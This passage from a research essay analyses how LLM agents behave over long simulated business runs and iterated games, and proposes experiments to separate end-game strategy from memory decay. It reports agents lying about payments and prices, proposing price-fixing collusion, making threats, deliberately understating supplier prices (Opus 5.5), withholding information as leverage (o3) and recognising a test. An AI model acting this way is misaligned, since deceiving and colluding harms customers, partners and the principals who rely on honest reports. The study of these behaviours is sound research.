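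The dollar amounts are not comparable with those from 2025, because Andon Labs also clarified the goal and added better tools for notes and reminders. But scores have also risen steeply within the new version, which the better tools cannot explain. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 averaged $35 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537.

A low balance does not show that an agent deteriorated during the run. Epoch AI, a research group, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. An agent can fall that far short by bargaining equally badly every day.

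Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th in November in a test of running a simulated vending machine. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, the model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that customers' complaints and a supplier's closure were traps. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. These were poor business decisions, but the model had hardly lost track of its situation, since it remembered how the simulation calculates sales.

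*AutoVend* (2026), which describes another vending test, likewise warns that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Agents still deteriorate in other year-long simulations. In *MerchantBench*, a test from July 2026, eight models ran an online store across 48 simulated years, and the best combination of model and software reached 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting, ignored feedback that arrived late, or wrote a wrong assumption into their notes and kept relying on it.

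Notes can also help. *YC-Bench*, which had 12 models run a simulated startup for a year, deleted older context and left a scratchpad as the only way to keep information. Scratchpad use was the best predictor of success. Stronger models may take better notes, so this doesn't prove that the notes caused the success, but it fits the idea that agents do worse when they lose their own history.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% as agents drift, and that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath simulated all 847 workflows, modelling the agents on the general characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and describes the losses as projected. The figures therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions and cannot show how often or how quickly a real agent deteriorates.

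### A year of emails between competitors

Vending-Bench Arena places several agents, usually four, at the same location, where they compete for the same customers. Unlike an agent running a vending machine alone, each has partners it could betray. The agents can see each other's prices, send each other money or goods, and email each other privately. Andon Labs scores each agent on its own profit.

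*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 simulated years. The August study covers 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. All 13 are older than the best models of December 2026. The agents had instructions to run a profitable business, with nothing for or against lying or collusion.

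The researchers classified each email in three steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the email without knowing which models had sent and received it. It looked for threats, manipulation and proposals to fix prices or divide up customers.
2. The same model listed the email's factual claims about such things as prices, stock and past payments. A program compared these claims with the simulator's records, and a materially false claim was enough to flag the email.
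3. The model then read a summary of the sender's reasoning for signs that any deception was deliberate.

They flagged 325 emails, or 12.6%. About 65% of these contained a false factual claim, about 21% proposed or hinted at collusion, and the rest were manipulative or threatening. Every simulated year had at least one flagged email, as did 59 of the 79 businesses. In one email, Opus 4.6 asked a competitor to join a price agreement at $2.50 for ordinary items and $3.00 for water.

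The exact rate is uncertain. Classifier models from two other companies flagged 11.5% and 10.4%. Together, the three models flagged 428 different emails, and all three flagged 192 of them. One of the researchers also labelled 50 emails by hand and considered seven to be misconduct. The first step found only four of those seven, so the true rate may be higher.

Flagged emails also include both defection and attempts to cooperate. An agent might cheat a partner by lying about a payment, or try to cooperate with its competitors at the customers' expense by proposing a price agreement. A fall in flagged emails could therefore mean more honesty, less cooperation between competitors, or both.

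### Misconduct became rarer

Li and colleagues expected misconduct to increase during the year because agents had lost coherence in Vending-Bench and cooperation had broken down near a known end in experiments with people. The Arena builds on Vending-Bench 2, whose prompt states that the business will run for one year.

The opposite happened. The odds that an email would be flagged fell by a factor of 0.895 every 30 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.836 to 0.959. A year contains about 12.2 such periods, so over the whole year the odds fell to

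0.895^12.2 ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter of their starting value. The confidence interval allows anything from 0.11 to 0.60. The odds are the chance that an email is flagged divided by the chance that it is not. If 20% of emails were flagged at the start, the odds would fall from 0.25 to about 0.065, which is equivalent to 6% of emails.

This result counts against a steady rise in misconduct from either cause, but it is a weak test of an end-game effect, which in people is concentrated in the last few rounds. The regression fits a single rate of change to the entire year, and the last two weeks, when such cheating might occur, are less than 4% of the year. Agents also sent fewer emails later in the year. In one of the study's analyses, 1,516 of 2,342 emails came from the first 180 days.

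The trend may also hide opposite changes in different behaviors. The overall rate could fall even if false claims caused by poor memory became more common, as long as collusion became much rarer.

Li and colleagues suggest three explanations for the decline:

- Early probing: agents test what they can get away with, then settle into a routine.
- Tapering near the end: scheming against competitors becomes less worthwhile as the year runs out.
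- Selection: the worst-behaved agents go bankrupt, leaving better-behaved ones to write the later emails.

An agent that reasons about the horizon could taper its lying and collusion as the end approaches, because only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. Goods that it obtains by lying in the last week are worth only what it can sell them for in the days that remain, and a price agreement has little time left to pay off. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the end of the game makes defection more attractive.

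Li and colleagues cannot distinguish probing from tapering because every simulation lasted 365 days. Each day that passed also left one fewer remaining, so a change caused by experience and one caused by the approaching end would produce the same trend. They would need simulations of different lengths to tell the two apart.

The researchers partly checked for selection by comparing each agent's emails only with others by the same agent. The odds still fell by 11% every 30 days, so the disappearance of bad agents can't be the whole explanation.

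Bankruptcies could still have improved the survivors' behaviour. The odds of a flagged email were 1.65 times as high when at least one of the last five emails from the same competitor had been flagged, much as agents in the dilemma react to past defections. If the competitors who provoked such replies went bankrupt, the survivors would have had less to react to, so the same agent would have written fewer flagged emails without learning anything or looking ahead to the end.

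### Confusion or deceit?

Since most flagged emails contained false claims, the agents might just have been confused. Li and colleagues examined this in several ways, starting with promises to send money or goods, which they could check against the simulator's records:

| Promise made in | Number of promises | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged email | 58 | 56.9% |
| A neutral email | 467 | 31.5% |

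Agents kept a larger share of their promises in flagged emails than in neutral ones. This was true of all four models that made enough promises of both kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 83% of its promises in flagged emails and 29% in neutral ones. If agents wrote flagged emails when they were too disorganised to act on their own words, they should have kept fewer of the promises in them. Li and colleagues conclude that an inability to follow through cannot explain the misconduct.

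This conclusion is sound for promises, but it doesn't extend easily to false claims. Carrying out a plan and recalling a past transaction are different abilities, and an agent could be good at only one of them. The two groups of promises may also differ in kind. An agent that offers money as part of a price agreement may intend to pay at once, whereas a friendly offer to share stock at some point is easy to neglect. The agents broke more than two-thirds of their promises in neutral emails, and forgetting could partly explain this.

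The reasoning summaries gave little evidence of deliberate lies in the flagged emails, though they leave out much of a model's reasoning. Of the 218 flagged emails with a summary, the sender's reasoning confirmed bad intent in 33, and in none of the 131 that contained false claims. The summaries also revealed 69 emails in which the sender knowingly misrepresented something and neither of the first two steps had caught it.

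About 85% of the agents' false claims concerned past actions, mainly payments (137 claims) and transfers of goods (70). An agent could check any payment in its bank record. In 73% of the false payment claims, the agent had looked at that record within the previous simulated day and still got the payment wrong.

Agents often made false claims even when they had the relevant information. When an agent had checked a relevant record just before sending an email, 44% of its claims were false, compared with 29% otherwise. The difference was not statistically significant after allowing for the type of claim and the model. Agents may check more often in complicated situations, where errors would also be more likely.

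No tool showed past transfers of goods. An agent could see its current stock, but sales and deliveries also change stock, and the agent could have cleanly checked only four of the 70 false claims this way. To describe a transfer correctly, it had to remember what it had done or find it in its notes. A false claim could therefore result from a failing memory, poor notes or a lie, and Li and colleagues state that they cannot tell these apart from their data.

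Agents checked their stock just before 51% of the false transfer claims and 16% of the true ones. They may have been confused and looked for evidence in the wrong place, but an agent preparing to lie might also check its stock first.

Andon Labs notes that models misremember prices all the time, so it uses a stricter rule for its newer models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context or the reasoning shows that the model made the number up.

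Claude Opus 5.5 met this standard on day 200 of a run without competitors. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. It needed an accurate record of the true prices to calculate the false ones, so it had not lost track when it committed this late misconduct.

A model may break an agreement because it has forgotten it, so the time between the agreement and the breach matters. In an Arena game described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The model had probably not forgotten its own proposal, but if the same breach had come 200 days later, it could have been a lapse of memory.

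Andon Labs' rule can also miss lies. Once the record of a transfer has dropped out of an agent's context, the rule treats a false claim about the transfer as an honest mistake unless the agent's reasoning shows it was a lie. As a run gets longer, more records drop out, so lies about past events become harder to identify.

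## Experiments that separate strategy from deterioration

In a game of fixed length, the number of rounds an agent has played determines the number it has left. Every agent that has completed 24 rounds of a 30-round game has 6 to go. If cooperation is lower at that point than earlier, the agents may be looking ahead to the end, or 24 rounds of play may have changed them. More games of the same length can't separate these explanations, a problem statisticians call collinearity. It affects Affonso's round-by-round cooperation rates, which all come from ten-round games.

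### Rounds played, rounds remaining and context length

A simple regression makes the problem visible:

cooperation rate = a + b × rounds played + c × rounds remaining + d × context length

Rounds remaining includes the current one. In a 30-round game, rounds played equals 30 minus rounds remaining. Leaving out context length for the moment, the equation becomes

cooperation rate = (a + 30b) + (c − b) × rounds remaining

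The data determine c − b, but not b or c separately. Suppose cooperation falls by 2 percentage points a round, so c − b = 2. Agents could be responding only to the approaching end (b = 0, c = 2), only to the rounds already played (b = −2, c = 0), or to both (for example, b = −1, c = 1).

Context length makes things worse, and it grows with every round. If the rules take up 500 tokens and each round adds 100, the context holds 500 + 100n tokens after n rounds.

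An experimenter can break these links by announcing different lengths to different agents, and by giving some agents extra text that has nothing to do with the game. Four groups with invented cooperation rates are enough to show how:

| Group | Announced length | Rounds played | Rounds remaining | Context (tokens) | Cooperation (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 1,500 | 85% |
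| B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2,500 | 65% |
| C | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1,500 | 70% |
| D | 30 | 10 | 20 | 2,500 | 83% |

An ordinary experiment provides only groups A and B. Cooperation is 20 points lower in B, but B differs from A in rounds left, context length and rounds already played. Cooperation is 15 points lower in group C, which differs from A only in having ten fewer rounds left. It is 2 points lower in group D, which differs from A only in having 1,000 more tokens of context. That leaves 3 of the 20 points to be explained by the ten extra rounds of play.

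The regression assumes every round matters equally. End-game defection occurs mostly in the last few rounds, so a better version would have a separate term for each of those rounds.

The number of rounds played is also a proxy for several mechanisms, since an agent that has played longer has had more time to learn and has more defections to react to. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots, addresses a similar problem by fitting a model with two predictors, the depth of the conversation and how often the chatbot has already behaved the same way in it.

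Adding past defections to the regression in this way is useful, but it can understate the effect of the approaching end. If the approaching end causes a defection in round 27 and the partner retaliates in round 28, the retaliation will be counted as an effect of past play, although neither defection would have happened if the end had not been near.

Controlling the record of earlier turns directly is safer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the experimenters set the share of errors in the earlier turns of a long task and then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy suffered from both the length of the input and the errors in it. Larger model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Measuring only accuracy by turn would not have separated the two effects.

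### What each explanation predicts

Five changes to the experiment produce different results depending on why cooperation falls. The table assumes a 30-round dilemma in which cooperation falls over roughly the last eight rounds.

| Explanation | Announced end moved to round 60 | Same saved game, fewer rounds said to remain | Neutral text added | Past defections replaced with cooperation | Cooperation made the better choice |
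|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon reasoning | Fall moves to the new end | Cooperation falls | No change | Fall remains | Fall disappears |
| Remembered ending | Fall moves to the new end | Cooperation falls, mainly in the last round | No change | Fall remains | Fall remains |
| Learning that defection pays | Fall stays near the same round | No change | No change | Cooperation recovers | Fall disappears |
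| Reaction to past play | Fall follows the first defections | No change | No change | Cooperation recovers | Fall remains if something starts it |
| Coherence decay | Fall stays near the same round | No change | Fall comes earlier | Little change | Errors remain |

No single column separates all five explanations. Moving the announced end shows whether the end matters, as it did when Anderson and colleagues compared students who expected six rounds with students who expected eleven. But an agent that calculates and an agent that remembers will both defect later if the end moves to round 60. Only changing the payoffs, the test in the last column, distinguishes them. This makes it especially informative that Bin Tareaf found Qwen3-32B still defected in 32% of last rounds after the payoffs changed.

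Replacing the history with an invented record of mutual cooperation, as Liu and colleagues did, cannot separate learning from reaction to past play, because it removes both the partner's defections and the evidence that defecting earns more points. To separate them, the experimenter could invent a record in which the partner always cooperates and the agent defects a few times, earning 5 points each time. An agent that learns from payoffs would then have a reason to defect, but one that only retaliates would not. Some agents may just repeat their own past moves, so a second record should contain the same moves with fewer points for defecting.

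The entries are only tendencies. A selfish agent that reasons about the horizon also has to guess what its partner will do. If the record shows only cooperation, the agent may wait until round 30 to defect instead of starting in round 27.

### Changing only the number of rounds left

In the regression example, groups A and C knew the length of their games from the start. They may therefore have played the first ten rounds differently, and their records would differ as well as their futures. No experimenter can give the same person one past and two futures, but this is easy with a language model, whose knowledge of the game is all in its context. The saved-state test works as follows:

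1. Two agents play 20 rounds, and the experimenter saves the complete prompt for one agent's next choice.
2. The experimenter makes several copies and changes only the number of rounds said to remain, for example to 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 40.
3. The model chooses its next move many times from each copy.
4. The experimenter repeats this with many saved games, including some in which nobody has defected.

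If the model cooperates 80% of the time when told that 40 rounds remain and 25% of the time when told that one remains, the stated number caused the difference, because both copies of the agent have played the same rounds and seen the same defections, and their prompts are practically the same length.

If each line of the record includes a phrase like "round 12 of 30", the experimenter has to change every line, or the copy will contain conflicting lengths. Teo's explicit last round may have had this flaw. If the model can see its own earlier reasoning, the experimenter also has to check that reasoning for remarks about the length. It is simpler to state the length in only one place and to save games in which the agents have not yet discussed the end.

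Many replies from one saved game provide a lot of information about that game but little about others. With one reply per copy from each of 200 different saved games, the difference between two copies has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes nearly 800 games.

One copy should stay unchanged, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The closest real experiment, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows why this is needed. Li, Li and colleagues took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The tasks ranged from maths to database queries, and the five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

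Across 2,973 conversations, the change raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264, the gain was 0.069 with the short replies and 0.068 when Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word to match the length of each original reply. Almost all of the gain in that subset therefore came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening them.

They also changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it was given the whole task at once. At least one change improved the result in 64% of them. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly, and some would have gone better on a second attempt with no change. Rerunning each conversation unchanged would have shown how much of the improvement was luck. When they repeated 60 of the most influential changes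 twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times, even though they had set the models to be as predictable as possible.

In these replays, the user's later messages stayed the same even when the model's new replies might have prompted different ones. Replaying a game this way causes the same problem. If the experimenter changes an agent's move in round 12 but keeps the partner's recorded moves, the partner may appear to punish something that never happened. The saved-state test avoids this by measuring only the next move. To study later moves, the experimenter has to let both players continue.

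### When neutral text has an effect

Adding text should reveal coherence decay without affecting the other mechanisms, but text that looks neutral can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to its length. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Sonnet's responses drifted after the experimenters added up to about 280,000 tokens of bureaucratic prose, made by repeating one block of text. When they used varied prose, they found no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens, and they now attribute the drift to the repetition.

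Even a small amount of irrelevant text can cause errors, depending on where it appears. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a list of 400 simple records to process one by one while keeping count. The model miscounted in none of 20 ordinary runs but in all 20 runs with a block of irrelevant text before every record, although the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer. The added text had far less effect, or none, on the model's other work, such as adding two numbers.

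Extra text may also lead an agent to defect because it sees its context filling up and expects to run out of room, even with 40 rounds left in the game. *Lost in Context* describes "context anxiety", in which models that have the skills for a long task give up early because they misjudge the time and effort it will take. Such defection would come from horizon reasoning, but about the context limit instead of the end of the game, and the table would misclassify it as coherence decay. Telling some agents that they have plenty of room left would help to detect this.

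A sensible neutral-text arm would therefore put varied prose in one place, well before the choice. It would also repeat the round number and the game's announced length just before the choice, so that the extra text doesn't obscure when the game ends.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes simulated stock traders whose main goal was to reduce emissions, but who first spent a period pursuing profit. The older models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had more trouble returning to the main goal after a longer period of profit-seeking. The experimenters then replaced that period with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents drifted much less on almost every measure, so distance from the original instructions explained little of the drift after profit-seeking.

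In another arm, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. The more of these replies the agent had in its context, the less it pursued its goal, which suggests that it was copying the pattern of its earlier behaviour. This evidence is tentative, since most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. An agent that has defected for ten rounds may likewise keep defecting because its record is full of defections, even when it has no partner to punish and no final round is approaching.

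A follow-up with newer models shows why length alone is a poor test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most newer models hardly drifted in runs they had produced themselves. When the experimenters instead gave them a prepared record that contained the change of goal, only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on stayed fully on course. Most models drifted more after 32 steps than after 16, but the longer record also contained more examples of the old behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show whether the length or the examples caused the extra drift.

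### A restart with and without the old record

Andreoni's restart changed how many rounds people had left but could not erase their memories of earlier rounds. With language models, an experimenter can change the number of rounds left without erasing the memory of earlier ones, or erase the memory without changing the number left. The design below starts from the hypothetical 30-round dilemma, in which cooperation had fallen from about 85% to 30% by round 28.

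After round 28, the experimenter makes four copies of each agent's situation. Two copies continue with round 29 of 30, and two announce that a new series of 30 rounds is beginning with the same partner. In each case, one copy keeps the full record of the first 28 rounds and the other contains only the rules and the current round number. The experimenter then records the next choice. All the rates are invented:

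| | Full record kept | Record cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Round 29 of 30 | 20% | 45% |
| Round 1 of a new 30-round series | 60% | 85% |

The copy with a new series and no record of earlier play closely resembles the start of an ordinary game, so it should cooperate at the usual opening rate. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the procedure.

The announcement raises cooperation by 40 points whether or not the agent can see the old record. If it worked mainly by persuading agents to forgive, it should have less effect on agents that can't see any past offences. In this example, the agents respond to the number of rounds ahead, whatever they know about the past.

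The words "new series" might also have an effect of their own, as a new loan or a new week seems to have for people. To test this, an experimenter could keep the record in another copy and announce an extension, making the next round number 29 of 58. The agents would have the same 30 rounds left to play, without any suggestion of a fresh start. If they then cooperated 58% of the time, that suggestion would account for only about 2 of the 40 points.

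Clearing the record raises cooperation by 25 points in either row, but this result is ambiguous. Clearing removes clutter that could confuse the agent, but it also removes old defections to answer and evidence that defecting is advantageous. An experimenter who saw only the four main results might conclude that the agents had been losing coherence and that clearing their context had restored it, when they might equally have been retaliating for earlier defections.

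Extra copies can put these ingredients back separately. All of the copies below are at round 29 of 30:

| What the agent sees besides the rules | Long context | Old defections | Lesson that defecting pays | Cooperation (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No | 45% |
| Neutral text as long as the full record | Yes | No | No | 44% |
| One sentence stating the lesson | No | No | Yes | 40% |
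| A compact list of all past moves | No | Yes | Yes | 22% |
| Full record | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |

The sentence in the third row would state that defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. This tells the agent something a payoff learner could have discovered, but nothing about the partner. Adding the sentence lowers cooperation by 5 points, adding the list of moves lowers it by another 18, and expanding the list into the full record lowers it by 2 more, which makes up the 25 points.

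With 200 agents in each row, differences of 2 or 5 points could be due to chance, but a difference of 18 points is very unlikely to be. The researcher may conclude that old defections account for most of the record's effect and clutter for little. Neutral text on its own lowers cooperation by only 1 point, which supports this conclusion.

The researcher could not conclude that the agents calculated, because the 40 points gained from the announcement could also come from memory. An agent that remembers games ending in defection would also cooperate more when a new series begins. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter would have to repeat the design in games where cooperation always gives the higher payoff. The researcher also could not infer much about round 150 of a longer game, where clutter could matter far more.

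### Episodes of 10 and 30 rounds

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, come close to varying the announced length in an experiment. They put ten copies of a model in a simulated company and told them to maximise its total revenue. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could share information at no cost, but doing so didn't raise their own revenue. The main experiment lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated it with 10 and 30. Every prompt included the current round and the total number of rounds.

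The table compares the short and long episodes. Output is the number of completed tasks as a share of what a simple, fully cooperative program achieved in the same number of rounds.

| Model | Output, 10 rounds | Output, 30 rounds | Requests answered, 10 rounds | Requests answered, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 68% | 100% | 79% |
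| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 61% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 39% | 100% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 49% | 87% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 25% | 63% | 37% |
| o3 | 15% | 25% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% | 4% | 26% | 16% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that longer episodes mostly preserve the ranking of the models. The changes within each model are more relevant to late shifts in cooperation. GPT-5 mini completed 6.6 tasks a round in the short episodes. If the first ten rounds of its long episodes went equally well, it completed only 2.8 a round in the other twenty. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 7.7 to 9.3.

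Every model answered a smaller share of requests in the longer episodes, though the difference was negligible for o3. Agents gained nothing by withholding information in any round, so they had no reason to withhold more as the end approached. An ordinary end-game effect is therefore an unlikely cause.

The announced length could still matter in another way. In their private notes, o3 and GPT-5 mini often treated information as something to trade, and o3 called one piece a "great bargaining chip". An agent that expects 29 more rounds of trading has more reason to withhold information than one that expects 9. The announced length, rather than deterioration, may therefore have led GPT-5 mini to share less in the long episodes, starting in the first round. The totals for whole episodes can't rule this out.

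The figures are also uncertain. The researchers ran each model five times in the main experiment, and in the comparison of lengths, DeepSeek-R1's output dropped to 41% at 20 rounds before recovering at 30. Over 20 rounds, o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the main results but 71% in the comparison of lengths, so the researchers must have calculated the two shares differently.

Results for each round would make this a much better test. Round 10 of 10, round 10 of 20 and round 10 of 30 all come after nine rounds of play, but they have 0, 10 and 20 rounds left to play. If GPT-5 mini answered equally few requests in round 25 of 30 and round 25 of 60, the announced length would be a poor explanation. Deterioration would be a poor explanation if the model already answered fewer requests in round 2 of longer episodes than in round 2 of shorter ones.

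Yadav and colleagues' method for separating willingness from ability would be useful here too. In one version of the 20-round game, the program answered every request automatically, and o3 reached 95% of the possible output, so it evidently knew how to ask for information and complete its tasks. In another version, the program sent all the requests and o3 had to answer them, and output was only 15% of what was possible. The researchers conclude that o3 withheld information on purpose. In support of this, 39% of o3's notes contained language about withholding or leverage.

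The same conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. Its output fell from 50% in the normal game to 17% when the program sent the requests, yet only 0.1% of its notes contained such language. The automatic requests went to every agent that held a missing piece, so there may have been too many for it to handle. It also completed fewer of the tasks for which it already had all the information, and those tasks don't require sharing.

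An experimenter could study a late decline by switching on automatic answers only in the last ten rounds. If an agent still requested what it needed and completed its tasks promptly, while a copy in the normal game ignored its partners, a general loss of coherence would probably not explain the decline.

### Combined causes

One objection to these designs is that several mechanisms can operate in the same game, so the decline in cooperation may have no single cause. This is probably true of most long runs.

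The saved-state test can still separate the effect of a nearby end from the reaction to earlier defections if the experimenter sorts the saved games by their records. Suppose a nearby end lowers cooperation by 10 points where nobody has defected and by 40 points where the partner has just defected. The end and the defection then reinforce each other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the decline. The experimenter can instead remove one of them and see what happens. Replacing the partner with a program that never anticipates the end, as Affonso did, shows how much of the decline remains when the partner cannot start it.

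### Losing count of the rounds

A deteriorated agent may lose count of the rounds and cooperate through the last one. Moving the announced end may then have no effect on its behavior, even if it would defect in a round it knew to be the last.

Serval's experiments suggest that reminders can keep a model from losing count. With irrelevant text before every record, Qwen3-8B lost count within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. It never lost count when a short reminder of the correct count also came before each record. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, it lost count in 19 runs.

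A single reminder did not reliably correct the model's count. Serval gave one after the first mistake in each of 15 runs, and in 5 of them the model never returned to the correct count. In half of the runs where it recovered for at least five steps, it later lost count again. The model seems to have continued from the number in its previous answer. When Serval secretly raised that number by 10, the model kept the error in all 20 runs.

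Experimenters should tell agents the current round and the total number of rounds before every choice, and run another group without these reminders. If agents defect at the end only when reminded, they have an end-game strategy but lose track of the round without reminders. Experimenters can also ask a copy of the agent how many rounds are left, then discard the copy so that the question doesn't influence the game.

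An agent can know which round it is in and still misremember earlier play. In Serval's runs without extra text, the count stayed perfect while the model became worse at recognising records it had seen before. It also mistook new records for old ones, once in 3,860 cases during the first 200 steps and 39 times in 3,740 cases afterwards. An agent with the same weakness could know that it is in round 290 of 300 and retaliate for a defection that never happened. Qwen3-8B is a small model and ran with its reasoning mode off, so stronger models may not make such errors this early.

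### Endings suggested by the prompt

The remaining objection is more serious. Most of these tests tell the agent how many rounds remain, which may remind it of published experiments in which people defect at the end. Even a clean result from the saved-state test would therefore not show that the agent reasons about the future, because the agent could be repeating an ending it remembers.

Wording can reduce the problem. The prompt can give the number of rounds left without calling any of them "final", and the game can have an unusual length and an unfamiliar story. A comparison group that isn't told the length, like Teo's, is also useful. The experimenter can also vary the chance of stopping, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did, because a game with no fixed last round gives the agent no familiar ending to reproduce. None of these measures proves that the agent is calculating.

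A stronger test uses a game in which the right time to stop cooperating depends on the payoffs. The simplified example based on Ambrus and Pathak's model, in which three reciprocal players copy the average of what the others gave, has this property. The number of tokens they give in return for one extra token from the selfish player depends on how many rounds are still to come:

extra tokens = 3 × (1 − (2/3)^rounds to come)

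If each token returns m to every member, the extra contribution costs 1 − m and brings back m times the extra tokens. It is worthwhile when the extra tokens exceed (1 − m)/m. In a ten-round game this gives:

| Return per token (m) | Extra tokens needed | Rounds that must still come | Last round worth contributing in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 | 9 |

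The experimenter would program the three partners, explain their rule to the agent and ask it to maximise its own earnings. An agent that calculates how to do this should stop contributing after round 6, 8 or 9, depending on the return. An agent relying only on the fact that people defect in last rounds should stop in round 10 in all three games. One relying on the gradual decline seen in public goods experiments might stop earlier, but would have no reason to stop at a different time in each game.

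The calculation is demanding, so an agent that fails this test may still be thinking ahead, but less precisely. If the agent passes, memory would be hard to accept as the explanation, and the experimenter could then lengthen the context and give it the same problem again. If it still knew the round and the rules but no longer stopped contributing at the right time, the longer context would have weakened its planning, even though the agent might look more cooperative.

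## What the record of a finished run can show

Nobody can rerun a game with a model that is no longer available. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI retired after the data were collected, and Google set March 2026 as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Often only the log of prompts, replies, recorded moves and scores remains. A log seldom establishes why cooperation fell, but it can rule out some explanations and make others more likely.

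### What the agent knew

The prompts are the first thing to check in the record, because a paper's description of them can be wrong. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* stated that its prisoner's dilemma ended at random between rounds 7 and 15 and that the players knew the upper limit. In the raw records, every game lasted exactly 15 rounds and the prompts gave only the current round number, so the researchers withdrew their comparison with backward induction.

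Cooperating can be sensible for an agent that expects the game to go on, so the models' steady cooperation through round 15 did not indicate whether they had reasoned backward, and defection in that round would not have either.

The announced rule can also differ from the real one. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told a model before every move that the game had a 70% chance of continuing, but every game lasted 30 rounds. Under the announced rule, only about 1 game in 31,000 would reach round 30 (0.7²⁹). A model that noticed the game running unusually long might start to expect a longer game, so even a stated horizon doesn't fully establish what an agent believed.

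### Empty replies recorded as defection

A program has to record something when a model returns no usable move. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking often reached the limit before answering, and the program recorded these empty replies, 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves, as defections. The model's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% during the game. The first version of the paper interpreted this fall as strategic timing.

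The corrected figures for all seven models show how much the empty replies mattered:

| Rounds | Non-empty replies | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation in non-empty replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,518 of 1,600 | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 5–6 | 1,398 of 1,600 | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 9–10 | 1,361 of 1,600 | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 3,397 of 4,000 | 76.0% | 89.5% |

Recorded cooperation fell by 13.7 percentage points, but by only 5 points among the non-empty replies. Nearly two-thirds of the late fall therefore came from the program recording empty replies as defections. Some of the remaining 5 points may have the same cause, because Kimi K2's partners played against these false defections and could retaliate.

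Dropping unreadable replies can also hide a real fall in cooperation. Suppose 90 of 100 agents cooperated in the previous round, and 30 replies in this round are unreadable. In the first row below, no agent has changed its plan and the failures are random. In the second, 30 cooperators have decided to defect, and their replies are the unreadable ones because they wrote longer justifications, which the program cut off.

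| | Intended cooperation | Unreadable counted as defection | Unreadable dropped | Previous move repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in plans | 90% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 30 agents switch to defection | 60% | 60% | 86% | 90% |

Counting unreadable replies as defection produces a false fall in the first case but gives the right answer in the second. The other two methods are right in the first case and wrong in the second. It is safer to calculate the lowest and highest possible cooperation rates, by counting every missing move first as defection and then as cooperation. In the seven-model data, this puts cooperation between 89.7% and 94.8% in rounds 1 and 2, and between 76.0% and 91.1% in rounds 11 to 15. The ranges overlap, so the record doesn't prove that the models became any less willing to cooperate.

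A default can also make a model look skilled. In an auction in the same study, the program replaced unusable replies with the bid that theory recommends. It did this for about 89% of Kimi K2's replies, which made the model look like an expert bidder.

### Timing and mistakes

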